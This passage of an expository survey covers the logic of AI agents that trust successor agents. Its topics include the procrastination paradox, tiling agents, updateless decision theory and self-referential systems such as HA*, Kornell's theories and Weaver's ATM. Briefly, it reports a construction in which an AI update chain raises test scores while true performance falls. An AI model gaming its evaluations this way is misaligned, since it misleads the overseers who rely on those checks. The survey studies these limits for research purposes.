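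Suppose that a mechanical rule generates the series and that agent n reasons in Tₙ. Agent n launches the ship on day n unless Tₙ proves that it will launch on some later day. The usual techniques of self-reference let us state this launch rule in arithmetic.

1. Reason in Tₙ, and suppose that no launch takes place after day n. Then agent n + 1 does not launch the ship, so Tₙ₊₁ proves that a launch will take place after day n + 1.
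2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so there is such a launch. This contradicts the supposition, so Tₙ proves that a launch will take place after day n.
3. The same is true for every n. Every agent therefore has a proof that someone will launch the ship later, and none of them launches it.

Each theory thus proves that there will be a launch, although for any particular day it can also prove that no launch happens that day. These theorems can all be true only in a model with an extra "day" after all the ordinary ones. The constants κ have the same defect, since S\* proves that κ₁ is at least as large as each ordinary number and also that some number is larger than κ₁.

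### Goals that allow delegation without end

The theorem leaves room for chains in which each agent trusts the next one less completely. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes such a chain, based on work with Paul Christiano. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

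If ZFC is consistent, then for any particular n, PA proves by calculation that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Fallenstein shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is, even though their definition looks circular. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a proof of 0 = 1. The premise of Tₙ's extra axiom is then false, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it was, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. Hence T₀ is consistent if ZFC is, and the consistency of the later theories follows. Since the extra axioms are then true, the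 theories are also sound.

Consistency is enough to trust a successor's conclusions when they have the form "for every n, A(n)", where a finite calculation settles each A(n). If such a statement were false, PA could prove a particular counterexample, so any extension of PA that proved the statement would be inconsistent. "The ship never explodes" has this form if the ship's behaviour is computable. "The ship is launched some day" does not, so the agents cannot use this argument to put off the launch forever. Fallenstein's own example of the form is "do not destroy the world", a goal that agents can achieve even if they delegate forever.

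Weaver preferred another of Fallenstein's ideas, *parametric polymorphism*, named after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for data of any type. All the agents use the same theory, which contains a constant κ for an unspecified number. The theory's principle of trust is that if κ > 0 and A(κ) is provable, then A(κ − 1) holds. Suppose each agent must prove that its action will keep the ship safe for the next κ days. If a successor takes over tomorrow with the same requirement, today's agent can infer that the ship will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If it also proves that the ship is safe today, it has shown that the ship will be safe for κ days from today. Unlike Weaver's constants, κ can be any ordinary number. If κ is 0, the principle of trust does not apply, so the theory is sound for that value. Because the theory is sound for 0, the principle is true when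 κ is 1, and so on. The designers can therefore conclude that the ship will be safe for any number of days. The agents cannot procrastinate, because an agent that had to prove "the ship will be launched within κ days" would have to allow for κ = 0 and launch the ship today.

Weaver considered the matter unsettled. He told Muehlhauser that "something essential is missing" from the current description of the problem, and that researchers should also look for ways to change it.

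### Recent work on delegation

Researchers call this subject *tiling* because the aim is for an agent's desirable properties to repeat in its successors, like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Work on self-improving systems still cites the paper, including the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026). But few people still work on tiling. Demski wrote in *seeking collaborators* that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was continuing it. He added in a comment that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

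Demski and colleagues (2025) define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not want to modify that self, so the agent does not need to prove that its later conclusions will be true. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that changes its own later choices. One assumption is that each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what that choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit that this second assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

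*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, it expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. Under further conditions, the average error of an agent that learns from experience tends to zero. In *coherent care*, Demski describes his thinking about a next tiling theorem, which again starts from updateless decision theory. None of these results uses an assertibility predicate, and nobody seems to have developed Weaver's chains further since 2014.

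A different line of work studies whether an automatic check can decide which successors to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can always stop with an answer, accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Letting the check use randomness does not help. Weaver's agents are consistent with this result because they do not try to accept every improvement. An agent will not activate even a good successor without finding a proof that it is acceptable.

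Moser and colleagues also show that a check can work if it tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time and judges them by their test scores. But they construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls.

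## Do other non-classical systems affirm their own soundness more fully?

Other non-classical systems affirm more than S□ in some respects, but none proves that all its theorems are true while remaining consistent. The closest is a family of theories that Kornell (2017) describes in *On Sequents of Σ Formulas*. These theories prove that each inference they allow preserves truth, but their language has no general negation or conditional. Other systems keep both connectives and change the laws for □. They differ in what □ means, whether they have Capture (A → □A), and how much of Release (□A → A) they retain.

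### Capture for formal proofs

Weaver's Capture concerns informal warrants, but a consistent theory can also have this law for its own formal proofs. Albert Visser constructed such a theory in 1982. It adds to Heyting arithmetic (HA) every instance of

A → Prov(A)

where Prov means provability in the enlarged theory itself, HA\*. Visser and Zoethout call this the completeness principle, because it means that whatever holds has a proof.

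The construction relies on a translation of arithmetical sentences. Equations stay as they are, and for "and", "or" and "there is" one simply translates the parts. "If" and "all" receive an additional claim about provability:

- A → B becomes "A′ → B′, and HA proves this", where A′ and B′ are the translations of A and B.
- ∀x A(x) becomes "∀x A′(x), and HA proves this".

HA\* proves a sentence exactly when HA proves its translation. The extra claims ensure that A′ always implies that HA proves A′. HA can verify a true equation by calculation, and the translations of "if" and "all" contain these claims. HA\* therefore has Capture for its own provability.

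HA does not prove the translation of every instance of excluded middle. Let A be "HA is inconsistent", which is equivalent to its own translation. Then "A or not A" becomes "HA is inconsistent, or HA is consistent and proves that it is". By Gödel's second theorem, the second alternative also implies that HA is inconsistent. So if HA proved this translation, it would prove the false statement that HA is inconsistent.

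The translation makes no difference to statements that some number has a property that a finite computation can check. HA and HA\* therefore prove the same such statements. Since 0 = 1 counts as a statement of this kind, HA\* is consistent if HA is.

*Lewis meets Brouwer* (2017) describes the theory U that results from starting with PA instead and keeping excluded middle. U proves its own inconsistency, but it is consistent if PA is. If U proved 0 = 1, PA could verify the proof and so prove that U is inconsistent. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA could then prove every instance of U's completeness principle, so the proof of 0 = 1 would also work in PA. Excluded middle therefore does not make the principle contradictory, but it does make it useless, because U proves that every statement is provable in U. Visser and Litak consider it a strength of intuitionistic logic that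 it allows principles that classical logic trivialises.

Capture for Prov expresses completeness, the converse of soundness. If □ means provability in HA\*, then assertible soundness, Prov(A) → □A, becomes Prov(A) → Prov(A), which any system can prove. Prov also does not obey Weaver's law for "all". HA\* proves, by an argument Weaver takes from Feferman, that for each number n there is a proof that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1. If the law held, these proofs could be combined into one proof of consistency, and Prov(⊥) would follow by Gödel's theorem. But HA\* does not prove Prov(⊥), because HA would then prove it too.

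### The price of the completeness principle

Visser and Zoethout show that Capture is equivalent to the strong Löb axiom for formal provability too. HA\* therefore proves

¬¬Prov(⊥)

and so refutes its own consistency. S□ proves the corresponding statement about assertibility, ¬¬□⊥, whose meaning is open to dispute. But ¬¬Prov(⊥) is a statement about numbers, and it is false on the ordinary reading if HA is consistent. HA\* is therefore consistent but unsound.

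HA can prove that if HA\* is inconsistent, so is HA, and therefore so is PA. HA\* therefore proves Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is the licence for the ship with the overheating engine. If the agent M reasoned in HA\*, it could build this ship, which would explode. The designers could avoid this particular accident by writing the licence as "the ship's computer eventually finds a proof of 0 = 1". HA\* proves a statement of this form only if HA does, and HA proves no false ones.

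Visser and Zoethout also discuss a more modest rule, which Parikh introduced in 1971. After proving Prov(A), one may infer A, where Prov means provability without the rule. This is the Release rule for formal proofs, and it works in classical theories too. If the theory never proves a false statement of the form "there is a proof of A", the rule yields no new theorems, because A already has a proof whenever the rule applies. But it can make proofs much shorter.

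Parikh's rule would let M infer A itself, not just □A, when M can prove that a procedure will produce a proof of A too long to write out. The rule would not help when M can prove only that each second of the flight has its own proof. The theory cannot prove that the rule adds no new theorems. Such a proof would give Prov(Prov(⊥)) → Prov(⊥), and Prov(⊥) would follow by Löb's theorem.

### Can assertible statements at least not be false?

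Sergei Artemov and Tudor Protopopescu's intuitionistic epistemic logic reads □A as "A is known". It has Capture and a weak form of Release:

□A → ¬¬A

Knowing A does not imply A in this logic, but it rules out "not A". This looks like a good compromise for M, because the designers could accept that M never infers A from □A as long as M could derive that assertible statements are not false.

The weak law is inconsistent with S□. Applied to ⊥, it gives □⊥ → ¬¬⊥. Since ¬⊥ is trivially true, ¬¬⊥ is a contradiction, so the law implies ¬□⊥. But S□ proves ¬¬□⊥.

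The assertible liar L, which is equivalent to ¬□L, shows why the double negation does not help:

1. By the weak law, □L → ¬¬L.
2. Since L is equivalent to ¬□L, ¬¬L is equivalent to ¬¬¬□L. Intuitionistic logic reduces three negations to one, so this is equivalent to ¬□L.
3. We therefore have □L → ¬□L, which gives ¬□L.
4. But ¬□L is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. It follows that L is assertible, which is a contradiction.

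In intuitionistic logic, A and ¬¬A are not equivalent in general, but they are when A is equivalent to a negation. The liar is equivalent to a negation, so for the liar the weak law is as strong as Release. The argument uses Capture only in the last step, where it needs only the principle that a statement is assertible once we have proved it.

Artemov and Protopopescu's logic avoids the contradiction because its formulas do not refer to themselves. Without self-reference, its two laws are compatible, because reading □A as A turns them into A → A and A → ¬¬A, which both hold. But an agent that reasons about the codes of its own sentences can form L, so it cannot use this logic for its own assertions.

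### Theories that verify each inference

Kornell changes the language instead. He considers a statement meaningful only if it is equivalent to saying that some procedure halts. For example, "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" qualifies, because a computer can search for such a number and stop if it finds one. The usual statement of Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, does not have this form.

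These statements are the Σ formulas, which are built from basic relations, such as = and ≠, using "and", "or", "there is" and a restricted "for all" that ranges only over the members of a given set. Kornell works mainly with sets and also allows procedures more powerful than a computer's, but the arithmetical case shows how the theories work.

A language of Σ formulas can contain its own truth predicate. Kornell defines a sentence as true if it has a *verification*, a record that justifies it piece by piece. A verification of "A and B" contains both parts, a verification of "A or B" contains at least one, and a verification of a "there is" statement contains an example. The statement that a sentence has a verification is itself a Σ formula.

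The liar paradox does not arise because the liar sentence needs negation, and the language has no general "not". No general procedure halts exactly when a given procedure fails to halt. Intuitionistic logic would bring the paradox back, since it can express "L is not true" as "if L is true, then 0 = 1". Kornell therefore rejects both classical and intuitionistic logic for the universe as a whole.

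The axioms of his theories are conditionals, written φ ⇒ ψ, where φ and ψ are Σ formulas. A conditional permits replacing φ with ψ, including inside a longer formula. It is not a statement, so it cannot be true or false and cannot be part of another formula. A proof is a list of Σ formulas in which each line follows from the one before by a single replacement.

Kornell distinguishes two principles that such a theory might affirm about itself:

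- *Correctness*: if a line is true and an axiom leads from it to another line, then that line is true.
- *Validity*: if the first line of a proof is true, then the last line is true.

Let T be a theory that contains some basic axioms about sets, and let C be its correctness principle. Adding C to T produces a theory that proves its own correctness. The correctness of T's axioms follows directly from C. The only other axiom is C itself, which is a conditional φ ⇒ ψ. From the assumption that φ is true, the new theory can infer φ, then ψ by C, and then that ψ is true. Hence C also leads only from truths to truths.

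This resembles the treatment of the jump axiom in S□, where one axiom covers all the main axioms and Capture makes that axiom assertible in turn. Kornell's theories obtain truth where S□ obtains only assertibility, because they can infer a Σ sentence from the claim that it is true, and vice versa.

### Why induction is missing

If a proof of n lines starts from a trivial truth, then correctness implies that the second line is true, so the third is true, and so on up to line n. The proof therefore doesn't end in a falsehood. Kornell's theory can carry out this argument for each particular n, in a number of steps proportional to n, but it cannot prove the general statement that no proof of any length ends in a falsehood.

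To prove the general statement, we would show by induction on k that line k is true. S□ does this with "line k is assertible", using an induction axiom for its whole language. The corresponding axiom for truth would have the hypothesis that, for every k, if line k is true, then line k + 1 is true. This hypothesis has an "if" inside an unrestricted "for every", so it is not a Σ formula and cannot appear on either side of a conditional.

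Adding induction as a rule instead would make a theory that proves its own correctness inconsistent. The rule would let one infer that line k is true for arbitrary k from proofs that line 1 is true and that the truth of line k leads to the truth of line k + 1. The theory could then prove its validity and hence its consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which Kornell shows also holds for his theories, only an inconsistent theory can do this.

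Kornell's theories have induction for decidable statements, meaning those that a procedure can settle either way. This is enough to prove that proofs using only the axioms of logic are valid. For such proofs, a simple procedure converts a verification of each line into a verification of the next, and one can decide whether its kth output verifies line k. When a proof uses C, there is no such procedure in general. "Line k is true" then means only that a verification exists, so induction for decidable statements does not apply.

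Classical systems can prove something similar for proofs of limited length. If PA is consistent, then for every n it can prove that no proof with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1, by checking all the candidates. Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs of such statements, and Kornell regards his own result, which limits the number of lines instead of symbols, as a natural variant. Kornell's proof follows the ordinary reasons for trusting a proof, one line at a time.

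Suppose M reasons in one of Kornell's theories and learns that an assistant has a proof of A with at most n lines. M can then derive A without seeing the proof. But M's derivation also needs a number of steps proportional to n, so it may save little work compared with checking the assistant's proof. If M knows that a proof exists but doesn't know a limit on its length, M can't derive A from that knowledge.

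Licences also become harder to state. "The ship explodes" is a Σ sentence if one can calculate the ship's behaviour, but "the ship never explodes" is not. M can prove the conditional "the ship explodes ⇒ 0 = 1", and the designers could accept this as a licence, but M could not then use it as a premise inside another statement.

Despite these restrictions, some of the theories are strong enough to interpret ZFC. At the other extreme, Kornell considers primitive recursive arithmetic, a system much weaker than PA that philosophers often identify with finitary reasoning. Adding the statement that its proofs are valid gives a theory that proves its own correctness. Kornell thinks a finitist could accept this theory, although it goes slightly beyond primitive recursive arithmetic.

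Kornell also defines an assertibility predicate, inspired by Weaver's but tied to a particular theory. A sentence is assertible if it follows from the theory's axioms and true Σ sentences by an intuitionistic logic that allows infinitely long formulas. Under certain assumptions, a Σ sentence is assertible exactly when it is true. Applied to ⊥, this means that no falsehood is assertible, a statement that S□ refutes. Kornell can say this because his version of Capture covers only Σ sentences, and the assertible liar is not one. His proof also assumes that the original theory and a transfinite series of stronger ones are valid, so it does not show that the theory can affirm its own soundness.

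Kornell calls the paper an unfinished draft. He says that some details need more attention and that he does not know how much of it is new. The argument for self-correctness is short and easy to check. His later results about assertibility use much longer proofs, and he has not worked out exactly what some of them assume.

### Adding a truth predicate to assertibility

In October 2025 Weaver published a system, called ATM, that has a truth predicate as well as an assertibility predicate. It avoids Tarski's contradiction by requiring the equivalence between A and "A is true" only when A is meaningful. We write T(A) for "A is true" and M(A) for "A is meaningful". The main axioms are:

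- *Meaningfulness*: a compound sentence is meaningful exactly when its parts are, and whatever is assertible is meaningful.
- *Assertibility*: two of the laws from S□, for combining warrants under "and" and "if".
- *Capture*: M(A) → □(A → □A).
- *Truth*: M(A) → □(A ↔ T(A)), and ¬M(A) → □¬T(A).

The last two items put their conclusions inside □ because A may be meaningless, in which case any sentence containing A is meaningless too. The □ lets the axiom express what we could assert if A were meaningful. Another axiom states that every *grounded* sentence is meaningful. A sentence is grounded if it does not refer to truth circularly, and statements of the form □A or M(A) are grounded whatever A is.

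Let Λ be the ordinary liar, "Λ is not true". ATM reasons about it as follows:

1. Suppose Λ is meaningful. By the axiom for truth, it is assertible that Λ is equivalent to T(Λ). But Λ is the sentence ¬T(Λ), so a contradiction is assertible. Hence M(Λ) → □⊥.
2. Suppose Λ is not meaningful. Then ¬T(Λ) is assertible. This is Λ itself, and whatever is assertible is meaningful, so Λ is meaningful after all. Hence ¬¬M(Λ).

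For the assertible liar L, ATM gives the same results as S□. Excluded middle for M(Λ) would make 0 = 1 assertible, as would excluded middle for □L. Weaver concludes that we cannot sensibly ask whether Λ is true, because we must know whether it is meaningful before we can know what its truth would consist in.

ATM is consistent. As in the proof of complete consistency for S□, Weaver constructs the sentences counted as false and checks that no theorem is among them. Here he builds a single set in infinitely many levels, with two new rules:

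- Whenever A is in the set, so is T(A).
- For every ungrounded A, the sentences M(A) and □A enter together at the second level.

Within each level, Weaver handles the implications in order of complexity, which depends on how deeply they nest the truth predicate and how many implications they contain.

Every theorem of ATM is grounded, and ATM proves that each one is meaningful, so if ATM proves A, it also proves □A and T(A). Although this includes truth, it is not a stronger affirmation of soundness than S□'s, because ATM affirms its theorems only one at a time, and only after proving them. PA likewise proves Prov(A) whenever it proves A. ATM has no variables or quantifiers and does not describe its own proofs, so it cannot state that all its theorems are assertible.

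A richer version with arithmetic could state this, but it could not consistently prove that all its theorems are true, because 0 = 1 is meaningful and the system would therefore prove T(⊥) → ⊥. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver claims assertible soundness but no corresponding result for truth. The new system gives a better account of the liar paradox, but M would learn nothing more from it about its own reliability.

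### Keeping Release and giving up self-knowledge

Ahrenbach keeps Release and gives up a different law. His two logics describe an agent's knowledge and belief, with KA meaning that the agent knows A. The logics include KA → A, so whatever the agent knows is true, and they let us infer KA from a proof of A. But they leave out KA → KKA, the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. This principle corresponds to the iteration condition, which the proof of Löb's theorem needs.

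The treatment of belief is similar. An agent never believes a contradiction, but it can believe something without believing that it does. In the first logic, an agent that believes A cannot also believe that it doesn't know A. The second, weaker logic requires only that the agent not *know* that it doesn't know A. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger requirement that the agent believe that it knows A. He considers this overconfident, and it would bring back the principle he wants to avoid.

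Löb's theorem fails for belief in these logics. Ahrenbach gives a small model in which an agent believes "if I believe p, then p" without believing p. The agent also knows KA → A for every A, so it affirms the reliability of its knowledge much more fully than S□ affirms the truth of its theorems.

However, a logic that avoids Löb's theorem can still face the liar paradox. Weaver's argument against Release also works for knowledge if the language has a sentence L equivalent to ¬KL, "the agent does not know L". KA → A yields a proof of L, and inferring KL from that proof gives a contradiction. The argument does not require the agent to know that it knows L. The logics are therefore consistent only if the language has no such sentence. Ahrenbach's models contain no such sentence, but he criticises the standard logics of knowledge for the same restriction. The argument does not apply to belief,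 because the logics do not assume that beliefs are true.

M could not give up this kind of self-knowledge anyway, because its knowledge consists of formal proofs and formal provability meets the iteration condition. Ahrenbach mentions the alternative of keeping self-knowledge and giving up KA → A, but he thinks denying that knowledge must be true would need a substantial philosophical defence. Weaver makes this choice for assertibility, where it is easier to defend.

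The table compares what each system affirms with what it gives up.

| System | What it affirms | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| S□ | All its theorems are assertible | Release, and excluded middle for statements about □ |
| HA\*, as in Visser and Zoethout | Whatever holds is provable in HA\*, but not the converse | Excluded middle, and the truth of some of its theorems |
| Intuitionistic epistemic logic | Whatever is known is not false | Excluded middle, and sentences that refer to themselves |
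| Kornell's theories | Each inference leads from truths to truths, and for each n, no n-line proof ends in a falsehood | "Not" and "if" as general connectives, unrestricted "for all", and induction for truth |
| Weaver's ATM | Each theorem, taken singly, is meaningful, assertible and true | Quantifiers, Release as an axiom, and excluded middle for meaningfulness and assertibility |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Whatever the agent knows is true | The principle that agents always know what they know, and sentences such as "the agent does not know this sentence" |
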